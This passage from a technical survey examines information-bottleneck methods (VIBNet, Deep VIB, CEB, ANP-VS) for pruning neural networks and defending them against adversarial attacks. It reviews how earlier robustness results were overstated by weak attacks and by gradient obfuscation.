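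Distillation accounts for some of that. Without it, accuracy on three tasks dropped by 1.8 to 4.1 points when 95% of the model was removed and by 0.8 to 1.7 points when 60% was. Dutta and colleagues did not use distillation when they cut LLaMA-2, a 2023 language model, from 7 to 3 billion parameters. Its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, rose from 5.11 to 11.8. Two other structured pruning methods gave a perplexity of about 19 at the same size. Wanda, which removes weights in a regular fine-grained pattern, gave a lower perplexity of 10.52, but the resulting network ran only 1.14 times as fast as the original, compared with 1.82 times for the network pruned with the bottleneck.

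## Attack tests of the bottleneck used alone as a defence

VIBNet's inventors measured only compression. The claim that a bottleneck alone protects a network comes from a separate line of work that began with Deep VIB, a method Alemi and colleagues introduced in 2016. None of the bottleneck networks in this section was trained on adversarial examples.

### Deep VIB

Deep VIB puts a single bottleneck near the end of the network. For MNIST, Alemi and colleagues used two fully connected layers of 1,024 neurons as an encoder. For each image x, the encoder outputs 256 means μ(x) and 256 standard deviations σ(x), and the network draws a code z from the corresponding normal distributions. The amount of noise therefore varies from image to image, whereas a VIBNet gate has one μ and one σ for all images. A single linear layer then turns the code into ten label probabilities. Training minimises

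$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(y|z)\right] + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\mathcal{N}(\mu(x),\sigma^2(x)) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0,1)\right)$$

which relies on the same kind of bounds as VIBNet. For one unit, the KL term equals ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1). A unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 costs nothing, because it outputs pure noise whatever the image. A unit with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 costs 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits, about the information needed to name one of ten digits.

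The tests used FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack on the first 1,000 MNIST test images. C&W optimises the pixels to find a change that alters the label and has a small ℓ2 norm (the square root of the summed squared changes). Under FGSM, an undefended network's accuracy was about 5% at ε = 0.35 and about 1% at ε = 0.5. The VIB networks were more accurate, and their advantage grew with β. C&W reduced accuracy to 0% for both the undefended network and one trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The VIB networks remained significantly more accurate over a broad range of β.

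Two details fit poorly with the idea that noise blocks small changes to the input. First, accuracy under C&W was surprisingly high even when β was almost zero, so part of the gain did not come from the information penalty. Alemi and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the classifier being approximately quadratic, which gives it more capacity for robustness than a linear one. Second, they switched the noise off at test time and saw no noticeable difference. Noise during the attack therefore apparently did not protect the network, though noise during training may still have shaped its weights.

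They then put a bottleneck on top of a pretrained network for ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The bottleneck network reached 80.12% accuracy using only about 45 bits per image, compared with 78.75% for the same design without a bottleneck. A C&W attack tried to make 30 correctly classified images look like soccer balls to each network. It succeeded every time against the undefended network, with an average ℓ2 change of 6.45, but only 17 times against the bottleneck network, with an average change of 43.27. The other 13 images were also misclassified, but not as soccer balls.

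### The conditional entropy bottleneck

Ian Fischer, one of Deep VIB's inventors, refined the method in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020). Deep VIB pulls the codes of all images toward the same centre, so it penalises even the information that separates the classes. The conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) penalises only I(Z;X|Y), the information the code carries about the image beyond its label.

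The practical version is simple. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, added standard normal noise ε to the output f(x) of the second-to-last layer and trained with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(y|f(x)+\varepsilon)\right] + \frac{e^{-\rho}}{2}\,\|f(x)-\mu_y\|^2$$

Here μ_y is a learned centre for class y, so the penalty draws the images of each class together. A lower ρ means more compression, because the factor e^(−ρ) falls from 1 at ρ = 0 to about 0.007 at ρ = 5. They switched the noise off at test time.

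In Fischer's tests on Fashion MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing, CEB had higher clean accuracy and was more robust to PGD than VIB at every ρ. Both methods became more robust as compression increased.

The results were more striking on CIFAR-10, where Fischer and Alemi trained 25 CEB networks with different values of ρ and attacked them with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. Many were more accurate under this attack than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had been trained against it. Their clean accuracy was 93.9% to 95.1%, against 87.3% for the adversarially trained network. If these results held up, the bottleneck would give better robustness than adversarial training without lowering clean accuracy, and without the computation needed to generate attacks during training.

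Results from the same experiments suggest that the attack may have been too weak. The undefended network scored 8% under PGD, although an attack of this size normally reduces an undefended network's score to 0%. Fischer and Alemi had also removed batch normalization from every network. With it, a deterministic network scored 0%, and CEB networks rarely exceeded 10%. Batch normalization is designed to make training by gradient descent easier, so removing it may have hampered the attacker's gradient descent too.

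To check whether misleading gradients were weakening the direct attacks, Fischer built adversarial examples on two other networks and transferred them to a CEB network. It resisted them even better than direct attacks, which he took as evidence that its gradients were sound. This evidence is weak because transferred attacks usually do less damage than direct ones, as they did against the network of Mądry and colleagues. One of the two source networks was also a CEB network and may have had the same fault.

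### The 2021 re-evaluation

Korshunova and colleagues, a team that included Alemi, tested both methods again in 2021 and concluded that earlier work had overestimated their robustness.

On MNIST, they based their code on the original Deep VIB program and trained ten networks for each β. They again found large gains under FGSM, but accuracy at ε = 0.5 was suspiciously high. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every pixel mid-grey. All test images then become identical, and a classifier can only give them all the same label, which is right about 10% of the time. An attack that leaves accuracy above 10% at this budget has therefore missed perturbations that would lower it further.

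They next ran PGD on networks with β = 0.01, the best setting under FGSM, using 40 steps of size 0.01 and ε = 0.2. Robust accuracy fell to zero as they increased the number of random restarts. Restarts matter when PGD fails from most starting points. If a single run has a 5% chance of fooling the network on a given image, at least one of 100 independent runs will succeed 99.4% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the VIB networks were less robust than the undefended ones when the attack used enough restarts.

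The CIFAR-10 tests used a ResNet-18 followed by the MNIST encoder. Under 20-step PGD with one restart, some undefended networks had higher accuracy than the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Since nothing had made these networks robust, the attack was failing, and results from the same attack could not support the robustness claim for CEB.

A stronger sequence of attacks reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to zero. It ran AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD on two losses, with 100 steps and five restarts each, and then MultiTargeted, which aims at each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and ten restarts. The accuracy of CEB networks under these attacks varied widely between random seeds, and the best network reached 15.8%. Korshunova and colleagues excluded the runs in which training collapsed, and all the remaining networks classified more than 90% of clean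 images correctly.

The 15.8% is an upper limit on that network's robustness, since a better attack could lower it. The sequence contained only gradient-based attacks, without Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that needs no gradients. The 15.8% is already far below the 44.04% that the network of Mądry and colleagues kept under AutoAttack. Still, some CEB networks did significantly better than undefended ones under the strongest attack, and Korshunova and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive on whether bottlenecks help at all. They could not explain the differences between seeds, which might come from poor initialization, the difficulty of training a bottleneck, or an imperfect attack.

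### Flat loss surfaces

To see why PGD struggled, they plotted the cross-entropy loss of the 15.8% network around individual test images. The loss of adversarially trained networks typically slopes smoothly inside the budget, but the CEB network's loss had wide, flat areas.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack as long as its direction is right. Where the loss is nearly flat, however, the direction may have little to do with where the loss eventually rises. The cross-entropy gradient can also round to zero, because it shrinks with the probability the network assigns to wrong labels. If the correct label's score is 20 above the others, that probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and at a gap somewhat above 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. A loss based on the difference between scores avoids this rounding, which is one reason to attack with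 more than one loss.

The CEB penalty may encourage plateaus. It pulls all images of a class toward one centre, and when an encoder does this well, a small change to an image hardly changes its code. But the loss is computed only at the training images, not between them, so the plateau can end abruptly well within the attacker's perturbation limit. Korshunova and colleagues suggest that CEB networks could be robust to changes much smaller than 8/255. Plain PGD was also misleading on the undefended networks after 1,000 passes through the training data, so the effect does not require a bottleneck.

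### Two toy problems

Real images make it hard to tell which features a network relies on, so Korshunova and colleagues also used artificial data. The problem described earlier has a large, fully reliable feature, x₁, and a small, 90% reliable one, x₂. A simple calculation shows how relying on x₂ can make a classifier easier to attack. The classifier predicts the sign of x₁ + w·x₂, and the attacker can shift x₂ by 1.

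| Weight on x₂ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after shifting x₂ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 100% | 100% |
| w = 5 | 97.5% | 70% |

For example, a point with label +1, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.5 has a score of 4.5 when w = 5. Shifting x₂ to −0.5 lowers the score to −0.5, which flips the predicted label. When w = 0, the attacker has to shift x₁ instead, and a shift of 1 flips the prediction for only 10% of points.

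The ideal bottleneck corresponds to w = 0. Noise in the code may help explain why the trained VIB classifier relied on x₂ anyway. When x₁ is close to zero, noise can hide its sign, and x₂ then provides a second clue that is correct 90% of the time. An encoder could avoid this by converting x₁ to a binary signal before the noise is added, but gradient descent may not find that solution.

The second problem has one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and 100 weak ones. Each weak feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and an average of 0.3 in the direction of the label. Adding up the weak features gives the right label 99.9% of the time, so a classifier can gain accuracy by relying on them, but an attacker can reverse their average by shifting each one by 0.6. On this problem the VIB classifier was more robust than an ordinary linear one, but only when the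 noise stayed on at test time. That is a bad sign for VIBNet, which runs without noise after pruning.

### How to test a noisy network fairly

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes three ways a defence can spoil an attacker's gradients. The gradients can be shattered (missing or wrong, for instance because a layer rounds its output), stochastic (different on every pass), or vanishing or exploding. The flat surfaces of CEB networks are a case of vanishing gradients, and switching off the noise at test time does not fix this. A bottleneck that keeps its noise on also has stochastic gradients.

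The usual remedy for noise is to average it out. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) explains the technique, called expectation over transformation. Instead of one gradient, the attacker uses the average of n:

$$\omega \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(h_i(x), y)$$

where h_i is the network with its i-th draw of noise. Suppose that the true gradient for one pixel is 0.1 and the noise adds a standard deviation of 1. A single draw has the right sign only 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The average of 100 draws has the right sign 84% of the time. The tester should average the predictions too, or else an attack may seem to succeed or fail because of one unusual draw. Alemi and colleagues averaged 12 draws for both purposes in 2016, so stochastic gradients were probably not the main weakness of their tests. They had no multi-step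 attack within a fixed budget and no random restarts.

Averaging does not help an attack where the loss is flat, so the attack needs restarts, several losses and at least one gradient-free alternative. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) suggests checking that gradient-based attacks do more damage than gradient-free ones. Gradient-based attacks have more information, so if they do less damage, something is wrong with the gradients. A larger budget should also never make an attack less successful, because it allows every change that the smaller one does.

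Passing such checks does not prove that a defence is sound. Researchers often treat a checklist of five known symptoms of gradient obfuscation as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, constructed a counterexample for defences that inject noise. Obfuscation was the main source of the apparent robustness, but the checklist did not reveal this.

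### Later claims and the attacks behind them

Work on bottlenecks as a stand-alone defence continued after 2021, mostly with weak attacks.

*Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2024) modifies the VIB loss. The new loss, called VUB, replaces the constant label entropy that VIB drops with the entropy of the classifier's own predictions, capped at the label entropy. This tightens the bound and, in practice, rewards less confident predictions. Weingarten and colleagues tested on ImageNet with a pretrained network, as Alemi and colleagues had done. The table gives their results for β = 0.01.

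| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM success, ε = 0.1 | FGSM success, ε = 0.5 | Average ℓ2 change for C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77.2% | 68.9% | 67.7% | 788 |
| VIB | 72.8% | 53.5% | 62.0% | 3,318 |
| VUB | 75.0% | 57.6% | 64.3% | 1,564 |

The first row fails the check on budgets because FGSM succeeded slightly less often against the undefended network at ε = 0.5 than at ε = 0.1. A single large step can overshoot, so these figures mainly measure how well one step works, and there are no PGD or AutoAttack results to compare them with. VUB recovered some of the clean accuracy that VIB had lost, but FGSM succeeded against it more often than against VIB at both budgets. If less confident predictions give the attacker better gradients, part of VIB's lead could come from gradient obfuscation.

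Their results on text are harder to dismiss. They attacked BERT-based classifiers of film reviews with two methods that misspell or replace words. In a test on only 200 reviews, one of these methods, PWWS, fooled the undefended classifier every time, the best VIB version 41.6% of the time and the best VUB version 28.4%. Both attacks choose words by querying the classifier and do not follow its gradients, so flat loss surfaces cannot easily explain the gain. Noise might explain it, because the classifiers drew a fresh code for each prediction without averaging, which makes it harder to tell which words matter. More compression did not help, since at β = 0.1 PWWS fooled VIB 99.1% of the time and VUB 100%.

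*Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues, 2024) compared a bottleneck in the second-to-last layer with one near the input. Both versions were more robust to attack than ordinary networks, and the deep bottleneck nearly always did better than the shallow one. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, FGSM reduced accuracy by 68.6 percentage points in the ordinary network, 42.9 with the shallow bottleneck and 34.1 with the deep one.

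However, the bottlenecks differed in more than depth. The deep one learned from the labels, while the shallow one learned to reproduce the early features of a large pretrained model. The shallow one also passed on about 580 bits of information per CIFAR-10 image, compared with about 32 for the deep one.

The attacks were FGSM, C&W and two others that concentrate on fewer pixels, without PGD or AutoAttack. C&W lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 88.9 points, slightly more than the 85.25% average clean accuracy reported for CIFAR-10, so the figures can only be approximate. It lowered the deep bottleneck's accuracy by only 6.5 points, about a fifth of the drop caused by FGSM. An attack that optimises over many steps should not do so much less damage than a single-step attack, even allowing for the smaller changes C&W makes. Furutanpey and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks resist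 attacks on a few important pixels better than attacks on many pixels. Obfuscated gradients would produce the same pattern, since C&W depends on following gradients for many steps.

*Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with wrong labels in the training data. Its method, LaT-IB, uses two encoders, one for features that fit the correct labels and one for features that fit the errors. The paper also tests LaT-IB against attacks, on a version of CIFAR-10 in which about 9% of the labels are wrong. LaT-IB scored 94.17% on clean images and 49.64% at ε = 0.2, while plain VIB scored 86.11% and 36.63%. The 49.64% is doubtful because the only attack was FGSM, which had already overstated the robustness of Deep VIB. A budget of 0.2 is more than six times the usual 8/255, and robust accuracy near 50% at that budget would be extraordinary without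 adversarial training. LaT-IB was also trained on images patched together from pairs of originals, so its lead over plain VIB may not come from the bottleneck.

*Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) applies a discrete bottleneck to radio signal classification. The network replaces each continuous code with an entry from a learned list. The paper reports that discrete bottlenecks significantly improve robustness to white-box attacks. However, choosing an entry from a list has no useful gradient, a textbook case of shattered gradients. The result therefore depends on how the attacker gets around that step, for example by ignoring the replacement during the backward pass.

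The most thorough recent test came from research on privacy. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, ran all four AutoAttack attacks on face classifiers, some of which used MID, a defence that penalises mutual information to stop attackers from reconstructing the training photographs. At the usual perturbation budget of about 8/255, no MID network kept more than 0.4% accuracy. Torp and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks with much smaller budgets. Each table cell shows the undefended network first and the MID network second.

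| Faces and network | Clean | ε = 0.0025 | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 95.8 / 95.0 | 12.2 / 0.6 | 89.9 / 77.0 | 96.0 / 92.8 |
| FaceScrub, ResNet-18 | 95.0 / 92.4 | 19.4 / 9.3 | 89.6 / 82.5 | 95.9 / 85.6 |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 83.8 / 80.2 | 5.0 / 13.9 | 67.5 / 54.2 | 81.8 / 57.4 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 85.9 / 73.7 | 8.4 / 16.8 | 74.6 / 45.2 | 84.8 / 46.4 |

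The MID network did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons under attack. It did better only on CelebA at ε = 0.0025, where both networks were already failing on most images. MID may not have reduced the information much, though. Torp and colleagues measured the dependence between images and hidden layers with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel-based substitute for mutual information. In the FaceScrub ResNet-152, this dependence fell clearly in only one of the four layers measured.

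The last column is odd because a change of 0.00001 is only about 1/400 of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale, yet the accuracy of the CelebA ResNet-18 with MID dropped from 73.7% to 46.4%. If the network still adds noise at test time, repeated attempts could produce a wrong answer by chance, and AutoAttack would count each one as a success. The test would then understate MID's robustness at the smallest budgets, whereas the early tests of Deep VIB overstated its robustness.

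## How the bottleneck is combined with adversarial training

A bottleneck alone gave little protection against strong attacks, so the next step was to include attacks in its training. *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020) did this with a method called ANP-VS. Like VIBNet, ANP-VS learns a mask for every neuron and filter and removes the units that are masked out, but it learns the masks on adversarial examples. It can learn them with VIBNet's penalty or with a related technique, beta-Bernoulli dropout, which Madaan and colleagues used for their main results.

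### Vulnerable features

An attack changes each pixel only slightly, but the layers of a network can amplify the change. Madaan and colleagues conjecture that this distortion of the hidden features is the leading cause of misclassification under attack. They define the vulnerability of feature k in layer l as its mean absolute change:

$$v_{lk} = \mathbb{E}\,|z_{lk} - \tilde{z}_{lk}|$$

Here z is the feature's value on a clean image and z̃ its value on the adversarial version of the same image. The vulnerability suppression (VS) loss, V, adds up the vulnerabilities of all features before the output layer and divides by the number of layers. A removed feature is zero with or without an attack, so its vulnerability is zero and removing any feature lowers the loss.

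Suppose a layer has two features, A and B, and the labels are +1 and −1. The attacker can shift A by up to 1 and B by up to 0.4.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Label +1, clean image | 2 | 0.2 |
| Label +1, attacked image | 1 | −0.2 |
| Label −1, clean image | −2 | −0.2 |
| Label −1, attacked image | −1 | 0.2 |
| Vulnerability | 1 | 0.4 |

Vulnerability by this definition measures how far a feature moves under attack, not how much harm the movement does. Feature A moves more, so it is more vulnerable, yet its sign still gives the right label. Feature B moves less, but its sign flips, so a classifier that relied on it would be wrong every time.

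The measure also depends on the scale of the features. Dividing A by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weight on it by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers A's vulnerability from 1 to 0.1. A network could therefore lower its VS loss somewhat without becoming harder to fool, unless something such as a penalty on large weights limits how much it can shrink its features.

### The training loop

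ANP-VS starts from a network that has already been through normal training on clean images. It then repeats three steps for each batch:

1. Run PGD against the network with its current masks, to get adversarial examples.
2. Update the masks to reduce the classification loss on those examples, together with a penalty that favours closed masks.
3. Update the weights to reduce J + λV, where J is the classification loss on clean and adversarial images and λ sets the strength of the VS loss.

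The code that Madaan and colleagues released includes these settings for the beta-Bernoulli version, which trains for 200 passes through the data. β is the strength of the mask penalty.

| Dataset and network | ε | PGD step size | PGD steps | β | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.3 | 0.01 | 20 | 4 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 10 | 2 | 0.0001 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

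On CIFAR, ten steps of 0.007 are enough to cross the whole budget. The MNIST attack is weaker than its budget of 0.3 suggests, since 20 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.2. An attack that starts from the clean image can't reach the edge of the budget, and a random start only partly makes up for this. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of the same size.

The weight λ on the VS loss is a thousand times larger for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, although the network and the attack are the same. The definition of vulnerability does not explain this difference, so λ apparently has to be tuned by trial.

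The VS loss is used to update the weights but not the masks, although the code's project page describes the masks as minimising both losses. The VS loss can make features steadier, but it has only an indirect effect, through the weights, on which features the masks keep.

### The adversarial bottleneck objective

An appendix to the paper, which first appeared as *Adversarial Neural Pruning* (2019), adapts VIBNet's loss to step 2:

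$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_{adv} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y \,|\, h_L(\tilde{x}))\right] + \sum_{i,j} \beta_i \log(1+\alpha_{i,j})$$

As before, α is μ²/σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gate on neuron j in layer i, and β replaces VIBNet's γ. The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the label, now given the attacked image x̃. VIBNet also multiplies this term by L, the number of layers, but this formula does not. In a network with 15 gated layers, a given β therefore prunes as strongly as a γ 15 times as large would in VIBNet.

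The penalty does not depend directly on the input image, whether clean or attacked. Its slope with respect to μ is 2βμ/(μ² + σ²), so for two neurons in the same layer with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, it pushes μ toward zero with the same strength, 1.6β, even if the attack barely changes one neuron's activation and reverses the sign of the other's. The attack can therefore affect which neurons survive only through the likelihood term.

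For the two features above, suppose the classifier's score is g_A·A + g_B·B, where the gates g_A and g_B are both currently 1. The loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·score)), and we ignore the gates' noise. The table gives the slope of the loss with respect to each gate. A negative slope means that opening the gate further reduces the loss.

| Images | Gate on A | Gate on B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.200 | −0.020 |
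| Attacked | −0.310 | +0.062 |

On clean images, both features help, so VIBNet would keep B as long as the penalty is weaker than B's small benefit. On attacked images, B increases the loss, so the likelihood term lowers its gate even when β is zero. A's gate stays open because the classification depends on A, even though A is the more vulnerable feature.

This works only if the adversarial examples are generated against the current network. If training reused the same examples, the gate on B would pass through zero and turn negative, because B reliably indicates the wrong class on those examples. An attacker who knows the new gate could then leave B unchanged, or push it further in its original direction, and the negative gate would make B count as evidence for the wrong class. Since PGD runs against the current masked network, both positive and negative gate values raise the loss, and the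 best value is zero.

Dai and colleagues dropped a term, ψ, from VIBNet's penalty. Restoring it would not make the penalty target vulnerable features, because ψ depends on how a neuron's output varies between images, not on how an attack changes that output.

The objective in *Adversarial Neural Pruning* removes features whose contribution under attack is too small to justify their penalty. The abstract attributes the robustness to the model's "ability to prune vulnerable latent features", but although the objective removes fragile features like B, it also removes perfectly stable ones that add nothing to the prediction and keeps vulnerable ones like A. The adversarial likelihood determines which features are kept, while the bottleneck pushes the network to be smaller. Another sparsity penalty could replace the bottleneck, and the main version of ANP-VS uses one.

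### Beta-Bernoulli masks

In *Adaptive Network Sparsification with Dependent Variational Beta-Bernoulli Dropout*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) gave each neuron or filter a mask that is either 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). The network learns a separate keep probability π for each unit during training, whereas ordinary dropout uses one fixed probability. Sung Ju Hwang co-authored both this paper and ANP-VS.

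During training, π is itself a random variable. Its prior p is a beta distribution concentrated almost entirely near zero, with a mean of about 0.0001. Two learned numbers per unit, a and b, define an updated distribution q. The penalty is the KL divergence between q and p, so a unit can stay open only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh this penalty.

With b = 1 the KL formula of Lee and colleagues simplifies to log(a/c) − 1 + c/a, where c = 0.0001 and the average keep probability is a/(a + 1). It gives these penalties:

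| Average keep probability | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 |
| 0.9 | 10.4 |
| 0.99 | 12.8 |

Most of the penalty comes from using a unit at all, and raising its keep probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds comparatively little. VIBNet's logarithmic penalty has a similar shape. This penalty also depends only on the mask's own parameters, so the attack again has influence only through the likelihood.

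For adversarial training, the masks maximise

$$\sum_{n} \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log p(y_n \,|\, \tilde{x}_n, z)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where z is the set of masks and n runs over the training images. Equivalently, one can minimise the negative log-likelihood plus β times the KL divergence. *Adversarial Neural Pruning* prints the first expression as something to minimise, which must be a misprint, because it would reward wrong predictions and open masks.

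A mask that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it during training with a smooth approximation:

$$z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left(\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right)\right)$$

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature τ is 0.1. If π = 0.9 and u = 0.5, z is 1 to nine decimal places. Intermediate values appear only when the two logarithms nearly cancel. For example, if π = 0.5 and u = 0.55, z is 0.88.

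After training, Lee and colleagues removed every unit whose average keep probability was below 0.001. Thresholds ten times higher or lower made no significant difference. Madaan and colleagues use the same threshold but call the quantity a "drop probability", which, taken literally, would mean removing the units least likely to be dropped. The remaining units use their average mask at test time, so the deployed network is deterministic, like VIBNet.

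The two kinds of mask differ mainly during training. A VIB gate can amplify a unit's output or reverse its sign, whereas a beta-Bernoulli mask is never negative and almost always passes the output unchanged or blocks it. VIBNet can set the signal and the noise separately, but the noise in a beta-Bernoulli mask depends on the mask's average. A keep probability of 0.9 gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, and one of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.

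Without attacks, neither VIBNet nor beta-Bernoulli dropout is clearly better. Lee and colleagues tested both on a VGG-type network, with three runs on CIFAR-10. VIBNet had a median error of 7.01% with 3.3 times fewer operations, and beta-Bernoulli dropout had 7.18% with 4.35 times fewer. On CIFAR-100, beta-Bernoulli dropout had both the lower error (29.27% against 30.09%) and the larger reduction in operations. Beta-Bernoulli dropout is their own method, though they report tuning the other methods on a validation set.

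### Pruning first and training afterwards

A simpler method, which Madaan and colleagues included as a baseline, prunes the network on clean images and then adversarially trains what is left. Its weakness is that clean images don't show which units will be useful under attack. If two features carry the same information on clean images, pruning may delete the more robust one. Later training might make the remaining feature robust by changing the weights that compute it, but it cannot restore the deleted one.

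ANP-VS avoids that order by updating masks and weights together. However, it starts from a network with ordinary features that are vulnerable to attack, so the first mask updates are based on weights that adversarial training is about to change. A unit that looks harmful early on can recover as long as its mask has not closed.

*HYDRA* (2020) suggests that the choice of mask affects robustness even when the weights are fixed. It gives each weight an importance score, keeps the k weights with the highest scores, and adjusts the scores to reduce the adversarial loss. When applied without fine-tuning to networks that had no robust training, this procedure found robust subnetworks. Structured pruning may not find equally good ones, because its choices are coarser than *HYDRA*'s selection of individual weights.

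*HYDRA* also lets the user fix the final size in advance, as does *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019), which Madaan and colleagues compare with ANP-VS. Like ANP-VS, the 2019 method prunes and adversarially trains at the same time. It keeps a second copy of the weights within the size limit and alternates between two steps. The first is adversarial training with an extra term that pulls the weights toward the copy. The second resets the copy to the closest set of weights within the limit. According to *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021), robustness fell as compression increased in the 2019 paper's tests, but a large network pruned afterwards was more robust than an unpruned one with a similar number of parameters.

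Of the 26 later methods that Piras and colleagues classified, most (15) prune a trained network and then fine-tune it, six look for a small subnetwork and train that, and five prune during training. ANP-VS is not on their list but is closest to the last group. Methods in that group need only one main training run, but each step is more demanding. They usually hold sparsity constant by restoring one parameter for every one they remove, whereas ANP-VS has no sparsity target.

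A more recent approach, *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025), trains for several sizes at once and aims for certified robustness, meaning a proof that no attack within the budget succeeds. Finding the best compressed network exactly is impractical because removing parts of the network makes the loss jump, so the method uses only a few candidates, such as the full network and a version with 70% pruned.

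### Training cost

Each PGD step in adversarial training needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. With ten PGD steps on CIFAR, each batch therefore takes about 11 times as much computation as in normal training. ANP-VS also runs the clean images through the network to compute J and the VS loss, which raises the figure to about 12 times, or about 22 times with the 20 steps used on MNIST.

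The masks add few parameters. The 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 4,224 filters, so two parameters per filter add 8,448 to roughly 15 million weights. *Adversarial Neural Pruning* claims "almost no extra cost" over adversarial training, which is reasonable for a single run. However, pruning does not reduce the computation needed for training, because it removes the units only at the end.

Most of the extra computation comes from choosing β. As with VIBNet, reaching a target size takes trial and error, and here each trial is a full adversarial training run. For 200 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, one run requires about 120 million forward and backward passes, compared with 10 million for ordinary training of the same length. Trying five values of β takes five runs, and trying each with three values of λ takes fifteen.

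The penalty strength β has to be tuned separately for each kind of mask. Lee and colleagues tried values from 1 to 8 for beta-Bernoulli dropout, a range that includes the values in the ANP-VS code, and from 0.00000001 to 0.0001 for VIBNet. Much of this difference comes from how the objectives are scaled. The beta-Bernoulli objective sums the log-likelihood over the whole training set but counts the KL penalty once, so β = 2 on CIFAR-10 is equivalent to 2/50,000, or 0.00004, per image. VIBNet already averages over images, but its penalties measure a different quantity, so β needs a new search even after this conversion.

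## Measured robustness, memory, computation and sparsity on MNIST and CIFAR

Madaan and colleagues tested ANP-VS on MNIST with LeNet-5-Caffe, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with VGG-16. They use "ANP-VS" to mean the version with masks from beta-Bernoulli dropout (BBD), except in an appendix that reports results for VIBNet's masks (VIB). Several findings that sound general, including the checks for gradient obfuscation, therefore apply only to BBD.

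### Test conditions

Each figure is an average over five training runs with different random seeds. The white-box attack was PGD with 40 steps, random restarts and a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR, slightly below the usual 8/255. *ANP VS*, the project page for Madaan, Shin and Hwang's code, gives evaluation commands with step sizes of 0.01 on MNIST and 0.007 on CIFAR. Neither the paper nor these commands give the number of restarts.

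The black-box test used adversarial examples transferred from another network. These came from an unpruned adversarially trained network for the defended networks and from an undefended one for the undefended networks, so black-box scores are not comparable between the two groups. The test may also favour the pruned networks a little, since attacks tend to transfer best between networks of the same shape.

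ANP-VS had five adversarially trained competitors, four of them dense (unpruned):

- AT, plain adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues proposed it;
- Pretrained AT, which starts adversarial training from an already trained network;
- TRADES, with its adjustable balance between clean accuracy and stability;
- AT BNN, a Bayesian network that learns a distribution for each weight and needs twice the memory;
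- ADMM, the 2019 method that removes single weights during adversarial training.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

The table compares both versions of ANP-VS with AT and with the dense competitor that had the highest white-box accuracy on each dataset. Accuracies are percentages, and ± gives the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | White-box PGD | Black-box | Memory (%) | xFLOPs | Sparsity (%) |
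|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AT | 99.14 | 88.03 ± 0.7 | 94.18 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| | TRADES | 99.07 | 89.67 ± 0.4 | 95.04 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| | ANP-VS (VIB) | 98.86 | 90.11 ± 0.9 | 95.14 | 4.87 | 10.06 | 78.48 |
| | ANP-VS (BBD) | 99.05 | 91.31 ± 0.9 | 95.43 | 6.81 | 10.57 | 84.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 87.50 | 49.85 ± 0.9 | 63.70 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
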